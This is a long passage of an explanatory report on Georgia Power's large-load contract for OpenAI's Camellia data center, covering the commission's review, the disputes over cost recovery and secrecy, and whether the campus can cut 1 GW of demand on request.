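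Both claims assume that the campus can physically make the cuts the contract allows Georgia Power to request. BTW Media also points to the effect of a cut on OpenAI's computing commitments. OpenAI will have promised computing power to customers and its research teams, and it can spare a gigawatt only if those promises allow for interruptions or it has another source of power.

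## The objections to the contract and the conditions of its approval

In the summer of 2026, consumer groups, environmental groups and some regulators argued over who would pay if OpenAI left its contract early, why the terms were secret and whether the elected commissioners should vote on the contract. Hardly anyone objected to the 1 GW commitment. PSC staff planned to object to the contract but dropped the plan after Georgia Power promised not to charge other customers for the losses when a data center ends its contract early.

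### Six weeks of review

The Current GA reported that Georgia Power gave the PSC a 100-page unsigned contract on 15 July. Under the large-load rules, the PSC staff had until 14 August to object, and the contract would count as approved if they did not. The staff had cleared six earlier contracts this way. An objection would have been the first under the rules, according to AJC's *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center under regulators' microscope* (2026).

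At a PSC committee meeting on 13 August, commissioner Peter Hubbard asked the staff what they intended to do. Tom Bond, the commission's director of utilities, answered that they would object "unless the company agrees to certain changes".

The same day, Georgia Power's lawyer wrote to the commission that the company would treat the contract as filed on 27 July for the purposes of the review, The Current GA (2026) reported. This extended the deadline to 26 August. Official documents therefore give 27 July as the filing date, although the commission received the contract on 15 July.

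Skibell (2026), in *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*, contrasted these 12 days with the 30-day delay that an objection would have triggered, during which the commissioners could have voted on the contract. With the new filing date, the negotiation stayed between Georgia Power and the staff.

Patty Durand, who founded the group Georgians for Affordable Energy, pointed out that the commission's energy committee would next meet on 27 August, one day after the new deadline. She asked why Georgia Power was "so concerned with disempowering commissioners", according to The Current GA's *PSC deadline arrives for Georgia Power's 3.2 gigawatt OpenAI data center contract* (2026). Georgia Power said in its letter that the staff needed more time, and there is no public evidence that the company picked the date to avoid the meeting. Still, the committee had no chance to discuss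 the final terms before they took effect.

AJC reported that the staff and Georgia Power filed their joint statement on 26 August, about an hour before the 4 p.m. deadline. In it, the staff wrote that they do "not object". Under the rules, that was enough for approval, and the next day Georgia Power described the contract as "deemed approved", although no commissioner had voted on it.

### The commissioners

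The commissioners disagreed about how involved they should be. Hubbard wanted the commission to take its own position, and asked the staff to object until the contract had "sufficient financial guardrails". He told The Current GA that the contract was far larger than what the commission typically approves in Georgia Power's long-term resource plans. Outside groups can contest those 20-year plans after reading confidential material under a nondisclosure agreement, but the OpenAI contract did not go through that process.

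Alicia Johnson, a Democrat whose district includes Effingham County, said on 13 August that a customer needing this much energy should expect "an equal amount of rigor and scrutiny". She said the commissioners, as well as the staff, had to understand every aspect of the contract. Jason Shaw, the Republican chairman, preferred not to interfere with the staff's work until they had finished.

Johnson and Shaw supported the outcome. Johnson said that, based on the record before her, the agreement gave "meaningful protections" to residential and small-business customers. Hubbard accepted that the staff had won a further guarantee, but said that it also had to be enforceable, and that enforcing it would take three votes on the five-member commission.

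Hubbard was then campaigning for a full six-year term against Fitz Johnson, the Republican he had beaten in 2025. Fitz Johnson had sat on the commission that passed the large-load rules, and he called them among the strongest in the country. But he also compared them to criminal law, which protects nobody if the authorities don't enforce it. The two candidates disagreed about whether the rules were good enough, but both thought they would achieve little by themselves.

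### The fear of stranded costs

The most detailed objection came in a letter to the PSC from the environmental groups NRDC, the Georgia chapter of the Sierra Club, and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy (SACE). They asked the staff to object and the commission to reject the contract unless it fully protected existing customers.

Their main concern was stranded costs, the money a utility still has to recover on a plant or power line after the customer who needed it has left. The groups wrote that most parts of an electric system take 30 years or more to pay off, and Fortune (2025) put the figure for new gas plants at more than 40. Hubbard compared Georgia Power's building program to a mortgage on "a massive addition to your home for a new roommate, big tech".

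The groups asked for a contract of at least 20 years. The 25-year term exceeds that request but is shorter than the life of the equipment. If a utility recovers the cost of a $1 billion gas plant in equal annual amounts over 40 years, $375 million would remain after 25 years, compared with $500 million after 20. The utility could still recover the rest if OpenAI renewed the contract or other customers needed the plant by then. John Wilson, the groups' expert witness in an earlier case, had warned that future customers could bear the cost if neither happened.

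An early exit by OpenAI would leave more costs to recover. Hubbard said in June that loopholes in the 2025 rules let a company make only four years of payments instead of fifteen. In August he said OpenAI could also leave before its term ends, without enough money in place to cover the remaining years. The groups cited a Louisiana case in which Meta won approval for three gas plants partly by guaranteeing that other customers would not pay for the project. According to their letter, Meta sold 80 percent of its ownership in the data center the same day, in a deal that lets it leave in as little as four years.

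Hubbard's account seems to conflict with the Georgia Public Service Commission's order of April 2025. The order describes draft terms under which a customer that leaves early owes its minimum bill for every remaining period of the contract. But it allows individual contracts to depart from the draft, and the staff can object if a departure exposes other customers to costs. Hubbard has been able to read the OpenAI contract, but the public can't check which exit terms it contains.

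The groups proposed terms similar to those that utilities in other states already use or have proposed. They wanted OpenAI to pay for at least 80 percent of its contracted demand whether or not it used the power, and suggested that the commission seriously consider 90 percent. For a 3,200 MW campus, that means paying for at least 2,560 or 2,880 MW. If OpenAI left before the term ended, it would owe the minimum payment for each remaining month.

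Hubbard doubted that the AI boom would last and feared that the company owing the exit fee would go bankrupt, which would make the fee worth little. The groups therefore asked for collateral in cash or irrevocable letters of credit, which oblige a bank to pay if the customer doesn't. They considered a parent company's guarantee weaker. They noted that in Virginia the utility Dominion requires $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt, less up to 70 percent for customers with good credit. At that rate a 3,200 MW campus would have to post $4.8 billion, or $1.44 billion with the full reduction.

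The groups probably reused text from another case, because their passage on exit fees refers to Alabama Power, a sister company of Georgia Power. This doesn't weaken the proposals, but it makes them standard protections for any large customer. The groups had not read the Camellia contract, so they couldn't tailor the proposals to it.

### The dispute over secrecy

Georgia Power redacted the entire contract, so the public copy contains only a notice of the redaction. Mark Woodall of the Sierra Club told the commissioners that reading all 100 pages had taken about five seconds. In NRDC's *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia Power*, Patrick King II, the group's Georgia policy advocate, argued that customers deserve to know what their commissioners are considering.

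Georgia Power argues that publishing its terms could put it at a competitive disadvantage because large customers in Georgia, unlike households, can choose their electricity supplier. The commission has generally accepted this argument. Confidentiality may have become more important to Georgia Power as more data centers arrive, since companies negotiating their own contracts would like to know what OpenAI pays. Georgia Power's parent, Southern Company, has another 8 GW of projects in advanced stages of contracting, according to Utility Dive.

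That is a fair reason to hide prices, but a much weaker reason to hide everything. Jeff Beauvais of the coastal conservation group One Hundred Miles said that full redaction "strains credulity" when the campus's location and projected peak demand were already public. He asked for stricter tests of what counts as a trade secret and for at least 60 days to review a contract, compared with 42 days for the OpenAI review, including the extension.

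The three groups listed the terms they wanted the commission to publish for every large-load contract. Some were already known in OpenAI's case, such as the total amount of power and the length of the contract. Others were not, including the collateral, the method for setting the minimum bill, and the "termination, curtailment, and early-exit provisions".

The competition argument is hard to assess for the curtailment terms. A rival supplier could use the number of hours in which a customer must cut its demand, because that obligation is part of what the customer agrees to in exchange for power. But OpenAI plans to announce such terms for its future campuses, so it isn't clear why they have to stay secret in Georgia.

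Wilson also raised a problem with timing. The utility may sign a large contract before anyone outside has seen its next cost-of-service study, which helps regulators divide the utility's costs among groups of customers. If the minimum bill turns out to be too low, the other parties will find out only after the contract is in force. The staff's private review is therefore more important, since it may be the only check before signing.

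In April 2025 the staff themselves had limited means of making that check. Georgia Power had given them a framework for setting minimum bills but no calculation they could reproduce, so they reserved judgment until they could see real amounts. By August 2026 they had reviewed seven contracts and could examine the documents behind OpenAI's. They were satisfied, though the numbers behind their conclusion are not public.

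### What Georgia Power promised the staff

In the joint statement, published by the Georgia Public Service Commission, Georgia Power made a promise covering its data center contracts as a group. If one of those customers leaves early, the company will not try to recover the resulting shortfall from customers that use less than 100 MW. The next day, Bond told the commissioners that the purpose was to address whether the commission can protect customers "if a data center leaves, or a group of data centers leaves," according to The Current.

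Georgia Power will also write to the commission within 15 days of learning that a large customer is ending its contract early, though the letter gives the commissioners no power to stop the customer from leaving. The duty applies only to terminations, so Georgia Power wouldn't have to write if OpenAI failed to cut its demand when asked.

OpenAI did not sign the joint statement, which does not name the company. Georgia Power made the concessions in the statement. They move the risk of an early exit away from households and small businesses and toward Georgia Power's shareholders and other large customers. OpenAI may also have accepted changes to the contract during the six weeks, but outsiders cannot compare the July draft with the signed version.

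Liz Coyle, executive director of the consumer group Georgia Watch, acknowledged that the deal seemed to bring some benefits. But she told AJC that the statement was "full of 'ifs'" and could still allow Georgia Power to shift costs to other customers later. The definitions partly support her view.

To find the shortfall, Georgia Power starts with the forecast cost of serving all its large data center customers over their initial contract terms. It subtracts all the revenue it has received or expects from them, so extra revenue from one data center can make up for another's departure. The company then subtracts any termination payments it has collected or is owed, the value of reselling the unused capacity or avoiding new construction, and any net benefits the data centers have brought.

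The word "owed" could matter a great deal. The table, in billions of dollars, gives an invented example of a data center that leaves owing $4 billion.

| | It pays in full | It pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast cost of all data centers | 60 | 60 |
| Revenue from all data centers | 52 | 52 |
| Shortfall before deductions | 8 | 8 |
| Termination payments owed | 4 | 4 |
| Capacity resold to others | 3 | 3 |
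| Shortfall as the statement defines it | 1 | 1 |
| Money Georgia Power actually lacks | 1 | 5 |

Under a literal reading of the definition, the shortfall is $1 billion in both cases, because the company deducts the $4 billion whether or not it receives the money. It is therefore unclear whether the promise covers the $4 billion if it isn't paid. The staff and Georgia Power probably meant it to, since they also wrote that the arrangement protects smaller customers from "any of the costs" of serving large ones. Joshua Peacock, the company's spokesman, also told The Current that Georgia Power wouldn't seek to recover "any resulting revenue deficiency" from residential and small business customers. But a future commission might have to decide what the sentence means.

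The calculation also relies on forecast costs, so the shortfall doesn't increase if a new plant costs more than Georgia Power expected. While OpenAI remains a customer, the commission can raise the company's standard rates to cover the overrun. If OpenAI leaves, it owes at most its minimum bills, and under the 2025 framework the commission can't revise those after the contract is signed.

Finally, the commission will decide whether and how Georgia Power recovers any remaining loss, including how much other large customers must pay. Georgia Power has promised only what it will ask the commission for. The promise is also based on existing law, and either side may propose changes if a new law seriously affects it. Georgia Conservation Voters, an advocacy group, thought the deal "might represent the cutting edge of data center regulation", provided a majority of commissioners enforced it in 2028,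 when Georgia Power next sets its rates and plans its power plants.

### How the objections fared

The table sets the main requests beside the public replies to them.

| Request | Reply by the end of August 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A term of at least 20 years | 25 years | Met |
| No charge to other customers if a data center leaves early | Georgia Power will not seek the shortfall from customers below 100 MW | Largely met, subject to the definitions |
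| A minimum bill for at least 80% of contracted demand | The staff reviewed the amount, which is secret | Unknown |
| An exit fee covering the rest of the term | The 2025 framework includes one, but OpenAI's terms are secret | Unknown |
| Collateral in cash or letters of credit | Georgia Power mentions "financial assurances" without giving their form | Unknown |
| Publication of the main terms | A public summary, with no required contents | Partly met at best |
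| Publication of the curtailment terms | No specific reply | Not met by the joint statement |
| A commission vote on the largest contracts | No change | Not met |

The minimum bill is the most important unknown. The groups wanted to see both the amount and the method used to calculate it, and a short summary could leave out both. Winckler reports in *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract* that Maggie Shober, SACE's research director, complained that the staff and Georgia Power had not explained how the company calculates the cost of serving data centers. Shober also asked what would protect customers if a data center stayed but needed less power than it had ordered. The joint statement addresses part of that question, because its shortfall calculation includes customers that have terminated "in part".

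The groups wanted the elected commissioners to vote on any contract above a threshold, such as 500 MW of demand or $1 billion of associated investment. Camellia's demand is more than six times the 500 MW example. Hannah Baker of the Sierra Club repeated the request after the approval, calling the agreement a step toward protecting customers but "not enough".

Under the 2025 order, the staff and Georgia Power must meet to discuss changes to the review process once the company has filed its first twelve signed contracts. OpenAI's is the seventh, so five more can take effect before that discussion is due. Georgia Power has agreed to publish a summary of each of those five when it submits the contract to the staff, so the public will know something about the terms during the review instead of after it.

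Bob Sherrier, an attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center, said the new promises expose "big problems with the data center contracts". The staff disagree, saying that each of the six earlier contracts met the rules and protected smaller customers. But the promise on early exits applies to those contracts too, and Georgia Power made it only when the staff threatened to object to the seventh contract. The earlier protection therefore seems to have been at least less explicit than it should have been.

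### Where the gigawatt came in

The groups' request to publish the curtailment provisions was about as close as the critics came to challenging the 1 GW commitment. They did not argue that Georgia Power should give up its right to cut the campus's supply, or that the right was too weak. Several of their objections would apply even if the cuts worked perfectly. For example, Hubbard criticized the lack of any clean energy requirement, and Woodall criticized the use of coal and new gas plants to power data centers.

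In their letter, the groups opposed letting a large customer permanently reduce its contracted capacity without paying for the change. For example, a customer might order 2,200 MW instead of 3,200 MW for the rest of the term, leaving Georgia Power with equipment it had built for the larger amount. This objection does not apply to curtailment, because a four-hour cut on a cold morning leaves the contracted amount unchanged.

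The groups didn't account for the commitment either when they wrote that supplying the campus would take roughly 3,000 MW of generation. They had reason to be cautious, since they couldn't read the clause that would make the cut dependable. They were also right that the campus adds to the need for supply. According to Utility Dive, a Southern Company executive told analysts that the contract takes the company about 1 GW beyond its recently approved capacity.

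The commitment could also affect the minimum bill that worried the groups. Under their 80 percent rule, OpenAI would pay for at least 2,560 MW. But Wisconsin Electric, one of the utilities they cited, bases its minimum on 100 percent of firm demand, which at Camellia would be 2,200 MW. If Georgia Power followed that approach, the flexible gigawatt would lower what OpenAI owes when it uses little power or leaves early. Other customers would then need to be sure that the cut saves Georgia Power the cost of serving that gigawatt.

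The joint statement, which gives the staff's public position, mentions neither the 1,000 MW nor curtailment. The staff may have left the commitment out because the 2025 rules direct them to protect other customers from costs and do not require them to test whether a data center can reduce its demand. The staff also did not make their approval conditional on the 1,000 MW, so if the two companies later agreed on a smaller cut, the promises in the joint statement would not change.

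## Can the campus shed a gigawatt when asked?

A data center can draw less power from the grid by doing less computing, sending work to another site, or running its computers on its own batteries or generators. Any of these could contribute to a 1,000 MW cut at Camellia. The table gives typical values for each.

| Method | How fast | How long it can last | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | Seconds to a few minutes | Days, if OpenAI accepts the delay | Lost computing time |
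| Capping processor power | Seconds | Days | Slower work, much slower at low caps |
| Moving users' requests | Minutes | As long as another site has room | Spare computers, and more demand on another grid |
| Batteries | Under a second | Usually a few hours | Buying the batteries, and energy lost in recharging |
| Generators | About ten seconds to several minutes | As long as fuel and permits allow | Fuel, exhaust and noise |

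### Doing less computing

Pausing a large training job can free a lot of power at once. The processors that train a model work in step, each waiting for results from the others, so the operator usually has to stop the whole job. The computers first save a checkpoint to avoid losing recent work. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, treated the time spent saving as negligible, since training often runs for days or weeks and utilities call for cuts only occasionally. The main loss is the time the processors sit idle, and they keep drawing some power unless the operator switches them off.

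The operator can instead leave every job running and limit the power of each processor, which stays under the limit by lowering its clock frequency and voltage. The power a chip uses for computing is roughly proportional to V²f, where V is the voltage and f is the frequency. If the voltage falls in proportion to the frequency, this power falls with the cube of the speed, so a chip running 10 percent slower uses 0.9³, or about 73 percent, as much. Real chips save less, because part of their power use doesn't depend on speed and the voltage can't go below a minimum.

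Colangelo and colleagues measured this trade-off on processors designed to draw 400 watts. Limits close to 400 watts slowed the work slightly, and lower limits slowed it more and more. Moderate limits slowed training from scratch more than fine-tuning, in which an existing model learns from a smaller set of examples. Capping needs no checkpoint and takes effect almost immediately, so it suits a sudden request from the utility. For a deep cut, it may be better to pause some jobs and run the rest at full speed.

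### Sending users' requests elsewhere

Questions typed into ChatGPT can't wait, but another campus can answer them. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with two 60 kW clusters of 80 processors each, in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago. The researchers reduced the Ashburn cluster's power over 15 minutes and held it down for three hours. Software that routes requests by how quickly each cluster answers moved about 10 percent of the traffic to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. In Ashburn, the wait for the first piece of an answer grew by about 30 milliseconds, too little for a person to notice. The paper calls the traffic "live", but a benchmarking program generated it.

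The Chicago cluster had spare processors for the extra requests. To move requests that use 500 MW out of Georgia, OpenAI would need processors drawing roughly that much power at other campuses. Keeping them idle all year would be very expensive. OpenAI could instead pause training at its Texas campus, for example, and use those processors to answer Camellia's users.

Moving work also raises demand at the site that receives it. Ashburn and Chicago are both in the territory of PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. The test therefore eased the load on Virginia's lines but did little to reduce PJM's total demand. For Georgia Power to get the full benefit, the work would have to move outside the utility's system.

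### Batteries and generators

With batteries or generators, the computers can keep running normally. Batteries respond in a fraction of a second, but they can supply only energy stored beforehand, and charging and discharging typically waste a tenth or more of the energy.

Generators can run as long as they have fuel. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI was about to start operations at an off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, powered by more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each. About 236 of those engines would supply 1,000 MW.

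Most data centers use diesel generators for backup. An opinion article in the Effingham Herald warned that diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and fine particles, and that the effect on local air would depend on how often the generators ran. A large diesel generator burns about 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour, so replacing 1,000 MW for four hours would burn about 280,000 gallons and emit nearly 3,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide. The net increase would be smaller because gas or oil plants running at the system peak also emit carbon dioxide, but the generators would release their exhaust near homes and an elementary school.

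Rules on emergency generators also limit how long they can help. Cummins, which makes them, describes a federal interpretation that lets them run up to 50 hours a year when a local authority calls on them to prevent a supply interruption. That would cover twelve four-hour events, but only about half of a four-day storm.

### What OpenAI plans to install

OpenAI has not announced how it will make the cut. In July, it described a project designed to "proactively reduce its power consumption", which suggests slowing or pausing computers but doesn't rule out batteries.

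Tim Callanan, the county manager, told residents in August that OpenAI plans to use batteries instead of diesel generators for backup power, according to the Effingham Herald's *AI Data Centers* (2026). Georgia Tech experts who answered questions that day could not say for certain how the backup power would work because they did not have OpenAI's detailed plans. Callanan was talking about outages, and batteries sized to protect the computers in an outage may be too small for a long curtailment.

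Many data centers have only a few minutes of battery power, enough to keep the computers running until the generators start. Five minutes of backup for a 3,200 MW campus is about 270 MWh, which would cover a 1,000 MW cut for 16 minutes. Without generators, OpenAI would probably want more battery capacity. One hour of backup for the whole campus is 3,200 MWh, enough to cover the cut for more than three hours. But energy used to cover the cut is no longer available for backup, and a strained grid is more likely to fail. OpenAI would have to hold some charge in reserve during a curtailment or leave part of the campus without backup.

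The planning documents have added little so far. The Effingham Herald's account of the regional commission's final report includes no environmental concerns about batteries or generators.

Large batteries are already a local issue. The Effingham Herald reported that a resident named Lak objected to placing them over permeable soil where rainwater replenishes an aquifer. County commissioner Roger Burdette promised to "dig deeper and work harder" on concerns such as battery fires, according to The Current GA (2026). If the county limits the size of the batteries when it reviews the detailed development plan, more of the cut in demand will have to come from the computers.

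Air permit applications could show whether OpenAI changes its mind about generators. Northern Data's application to Georgia EPD, the state's environmental regulator, listed 37 diesel emergency generators for a proposed data center in Maysville, Georgia. A similar application for Camellia would show how many generators OpenAI wanted and how large they were.

### The trials in Phoenix and London

The evidence that AI computing can follow a utility's instructions comes mainly from small trials. In May 2025, Emerald AI, a startup that sells software for this purpose, ran one on 256 processors in a commercial Oracle data center in Phoenix. Its partners were Oracle, NVIDIA, the research institute EPRI and the utility Salt River Project.

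Users could assign each job to one of four levels of flexibility. The software had to leave the least flexible jobs alone and could slow the others by up to 10, 25 or 50 percent, depending on their level, on average over three to six hours. It then chose which jobs to slow or pause. Colangelo and colleagues tested four mixes of jobs, in which training and fine-tuning made up between half and nine-tenths of the work.

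The local utilities set the targets for two events, on 1 and 3 May. Both times, the cluster met them by cutting its power by 25 percent over 15 minutes, holding the cut for three hours of high demand, and then raising its power gradually without exceeding its earlier level. In a re-enactment of a Californian emergency from August 2020, the cluster cut its power by 15 percent and then by another 10 percent. Over 33 experiments with 212 jobs, the software met every power target and kept every job within its agreed slowdown.

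The Phoenix team had measured in advance how each job responded to a power cut. A later trial in London was closer to ordinary operation, because the software didn't know when jobs would start or finish. Williams and colleagues ran a 130 kW cluster of 96 newer processors for five days. EPRI and National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, sent the cluster 22 sets of instructions, some without warning.

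One test recreated the surge in electricity demand when millions of British households switch on kettles and other appliances during a break in a televised football match. Another recreated the sudden loss of generation after a lightning strike in 2019, and the cluster cut its power by about 30 percent within 40 seconds. In other tests, it cut power by 40 percent in about a minute and held cuts of 10 to 40 percent for two to ten hours. High-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed because the software delayed less urgent ones. The cluster met all of its power targets, of which there were more than 200.

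| | Largest cut, share of load | Largest cut, MW | Longest cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 25% | About 0.026 | 3 hours |
| London | 40% | 0.052 | 10 hours |
| Camellia, full cut | 31% | 1,000 | Not public |

The Phoenix figure in megawatts is an estimate that assumes each of the 256 processors was drawing 400 watts and leaves out the rest of the equipment. The London cut was a larger share of load than the one Camellia needs, but Camellia's would be about 19,000 times as large in megawatts.

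Part of this gap is easy to close, because an operator can send a power limit to hundreds of thousands of processors as well as to 96, and each will respond the same way. But Camellia may run a few enormous jobs, whereas the test clusters ran many small ones. The largest job in Phoenix used 64 processors, and the software could reach a target by slowing some jobs more than others. If a single training job at Camellia uses 800 MW, pausing it provides most of the cut in one step but delays OpenAI's most valuable work.

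Another difference is that Georgia Power's meter will measure the power used by the whole campus, including cooling pumps and fans that may take longer to slow down. The Phoenix team measured only the power used by the processors, and the London team also measured the power used by the server racks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that large sites will have to control computing, cooling and electrical equipment together.

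Whether the campus can shed a gigawatt depends as much on its mix of work as on its size. In one Phoenix test, 14 of the 32 servers answered requests that the software was not allowed to slow. With the same proportion at Camellia, 1,400 MW could not be cut, and the other 1,800 MW would have to fall by 56 percent to shed 1 GW. If requests that can't wait took up three-quarters of the campus, stopping everything else would cut only 800 MW, and OpenAI would need batteries or another campus for the remaining 200 MW.

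Most of the people who ran these trials work for Emerald AI or its partners, but they let utilities choose the targets and checked the London readings against separate power meters. The results are good evidence that the method works on clusters of about 100 kW. The Effingham Herald reported that Camellia's agreement is the first of its type for a Georgia Power customer, so the utility has no comparable experience of its own.

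### A four-hour cut, worked through

Suppose Georgia Power asks the finished campus to cut 1,000 MW for four hours. If OpenAI used only batteries, its computers would keep running without interruption, but the batteries would have to deliver 4,000 MWh. A battery unit the size of a shipping container holds roughly 5 MWh, so the campus would need at least 800. At an assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour, they would cost $800 million, less than 3 percent of the $30 billion that OpenAI expects to spend on the campus.

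Recharging the batteries could be harder than paying for them. If they lose 13 percent of the energy, a full recharge takes about 4,600 MWh. If the campus may draw no more than the 3,210 MW in its contract, running the computers at their full 3,200 MW would leave only 10 MW for charging, which would take 19 days. Running them at 90 percent of full power would leave 330 MW, and charging would take 14 hours.

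Pausing training instead would require no batteries. The London cluster used about 1.35 kW per processor, including the other equipment in the racks. At that rate, a 1,000 MW cut would require pausing about 740,000 processors for four hours, or slightly more processors if they kept drawing some power while paused.

OpenAI could also combine the two, pausing 700 MW of training and covering the other 300 MW with batteries. The table compares the batteries it would need. The last column applies if Georgia Power lets the campus reach the full cut over 15 minutes.

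| | Batteries alone | Mix, full cut at once | Mix, 15 minutes to reach the full cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training paused | None | 700 MW | 700 MW |
| Highest battery output | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 300 MW |
| Energy from batteries | 4,000 MWh | About 1,290 MWh | About 1,200 MWh |
| Recharging with 330 MW free | 14 hours | 4.5 hours | About 4 hours |

If the full cut had to take effect at once, the batteries would need to supply all 1,000 MW while the training jobs wound down. This would use only about 90 MWh more energy, but the batteries and their electrical equipment would need to be more than three times as powerful. The unpublished terms on notice and speed could therefore greatly affect what OpenAI has to buy.

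Either way, the mix needs only about a third of the stored energy that batteries alone would. Roughly 520,000 processors would lose four hours of work, which would lengthen a three-month training job by about 0.2 percent. A four-hour cut therefore looks achievable, provided OpenAI installs large batteries or enough of the campus's work can wait.

### Why the cut has to be gradual

On 22 July 2026, the day OpenAI and Georgia Power announced their agreement, data centers in Northern Virginia suddenly cut their demand on the PJM grid by more than 3 GW. A single transmission fault caused the drop, according to Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. The grid's protective equipment cleared the fault normally, but the data centers' own equipment reacted to the disturbance by switching them to backup power.

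The switch removed about 3 percent of demand, Spotlight PA (2026) reported. Power plants were still producing electricity for customers who were no longer using it, which pushes up a grid's frequency and voltage. PJM took nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within its limit; reliability standards allow 30. It also had to use other equipment to lower the voltage. The Union of Concerned Scientists wrote that the fluctuations were detectable as far away as Illinois and that such swings can lead to blackouts.

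It was the largest of several such events. About 1,500 MW dropped off in July 2024 and again in February 2025. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, investigated the 2024 event and found that the customers' own equipment had disconnected all of the load. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said data centers are "too sensitive to the kind of voltage that they like".

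These failures also show that data centers can leave the grid on the scale of a gigawatt and run on their own power. The Virginia sites did so within moments, although they used polluting backup generators and nobody had asked them to switch. Camellia would have to cut its demand in a controlled way, when grid operators expected it.

A sudden 1,000 MW drop would be a third the size of the July event, but it would all happen at one site. It would equal about 4.5 percent of Georgia Power's system. Georgia shares a grid with most of the eastern United States, which would absorb much of the effect on frequency, but the voltage around Savannah could still jump. If the drop were spread over 15 minutes, as in Phoenix, it would be about 67 MW a minute, and operators could adjust power plants as it happened.

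After a large power plant fails, a fast cut may be worth the risk. If Camellia shed 1 GW in the 40 seconds the London cluster took, its demand would fall by 25 MW every second. When the utility has forecast a cold morning, OpenAI can start reducing demand well before the peak, so it has no reason to risk a sudden drop.

Restoring demand needs the same care as cutting it. Data centers that suddenly reconnect can disturb the grid much as they do when they disconnect, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*. At Camellia, paused jobs would restart just as the batteries needed charging. With the computers at 90 percent of full power and the batteries taking another 330 MW, the campus would draw more after the event than before it. The Phoenix utilities prohibited this kind of rebound, which OpenAI could avoid by charging the batteries later at night.

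Georgia Power might be able to enforce the cut without OpenAI's help by disconnecting part of the campus. If the six planned buildings used equal amounts of power, each would draw about 530 MW at full load, and disconnecting two would remove 1,067 MW. This would cause the sudden drop in demand that a gradual cut avoids, unless OpenAI had already shut down most of the computers in those buildings.

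Large backup batteries at Camellia would also create a risk. If a fault near Savannah caused the whole finished campus to switch to batteries, the grid would lose up to 3,200 MW of demand at one site, about the same amount that many Virginia data centers dropped together. OpenAI can reduce this risk by setting its equipment to ride through brief dips in voltage, and Georgia Power can test those settings before it connects each building.

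Grid authorities have started to press for such precautions. NERC found that most grid companies lacked adequate procedures for large computing sites and issued its highest-level alert, which requires the companies to take specific actions, according to EE Power. The Miami Herald reported that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, said in May 2026 that four groups of large users had disconnected in a test of routine voltage disturbances.

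### A summer afternoon and a cold spell

Batteries are well suited to hot afternoons, because the strain on the grid usually lasts a few hours and eases at night, when they can recharge. Pausing computers also saves more power in summer, because it reduces the energy needed to cool them.

A cold spell may last several days, but that does not always make the cut much harder to deliver. If Georgia Power needed it only around dawn, for four hours on each of four days, the campus would be curtailed for 16 hours in total. Batteries that took 14 hours to recharge would be ready again the next morning, but not for a second peak the same evening. The mix of batteries and paused training could meet both peaks, since its batteries need only about four hours to recharge.

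Sustaining the full cut around the clock for four days would be much harder. Doing so with batteries alone would require 96,000 MWh of storage, which would cost about $19 billion at the price assumed above, almost as much as the minimum investment in the whole campus. Smaller batteries would run out on the first day and have little chance to recharge while the grid remained short of power.

Moving requests elsewhere might also help less, because the same cold could affect several states. If OpenAI makes similar commitments at its other campuses, their utilities may call for cuts at the same time. Generators could run for four days if they had enough fuel and were permitted to, but OpenAI reportedly doesn't plan to install diesel generators.

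That leaves pausing or slowing the computers. OpenAI could physically stop a training job for four days, and weather forecasts would usually give it time to prepare. But the longest cut in the London trial was ten hours, and a four-day cut at Camellia would lose 24 times as much computing as a four-hour one. A three-month training job would finish about 4 percent late. OpenAI could pause different jobs in turn so that none lost all four days, but the total loss would be the same.

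## Does the commitment reduce what Georgia must build?

The right to cut 1,000 MW could reduce the capacity Georgia Power needs by 800 to 1,250 MW, depending on how dependable the cut is and how the company counts it. The finished campus would still add 2,200 MW of firm load, and serving that load with the usual reserves would take at least 2,750 MW of capacity. Customers benefit only if Georgia Power buys or builds less than it otherwise would.

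### How a cut replaces a power plant

For each future year, a utility adds a reserve margin to its forecast peak demand and compares the total with the plants, batteries, purchases and demand response it has already arranged. It then builds or buys enough to fill the gap. A dependable cut in demand makes the gap smaller, but the utility has to count the cut before it orders the plants, because canceling a half-built plant saves much less money than never ordering it.

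Georgia Power's *2025 Integrated Resource Plan* (2025), the company's latest long-term plan, defines the reserve margin as:

reserve margin = (capacity − peak load) ÷ peak load

Georgia Power needs enough capacity to cover its peak load plus a reserve margin, which is a percentage of that load. Its long-term target for the margin is 25.13 percent in winter and 19.09 percent in summer. Southern Company's utilities have a joint winter target of 26 percent, but each can hold slightly less because they share their plants.

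If the campus is running at its full 3,200 MW at the winter peak and all of that is firm load, Georgia Power needs 3,200 × 1.2513, or 4,004 MW of capacity. If it can leave the flexible 1,000 MW out of the calculation, it needs 2,200 × 1.2513, or 2,753 MW. That reduces the capacity it needs by 1,251 MW, including 251 MW of reserves.

Georgia Power may decide that it can't count on the full cut, perhaps because the contract limits how long each cut can last. If it counted on only 80 percent, it would plan for 2,400 MW of demand from the campus at the peak, which would require 3,003 MW of capacity. The commitment would then save about 1,000 MW of capacity.

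Georgia Power could also count the cut less generously, by leaving the campus in its forecast at 3,200 MW and listing the cut as a resource alongside its power plants. It would then hold reserves for the full 3,200 MW, so the cut would replace only 1,000 MW of other capacity.

| How Georgia Power counts the cut | Other capacity needed for the campus | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4,004 MW | None |
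| As 1,000 MW less demand | 2,753 MW | 1,251 MW |
| As 800 MW less demand | 3,003 MW | 1,001 MW |
| As 1,000 MW of capacity | 3,004 MW | 1,000 MW |
| As 800 MW of capacity | 3,204 MW | 800 MW |

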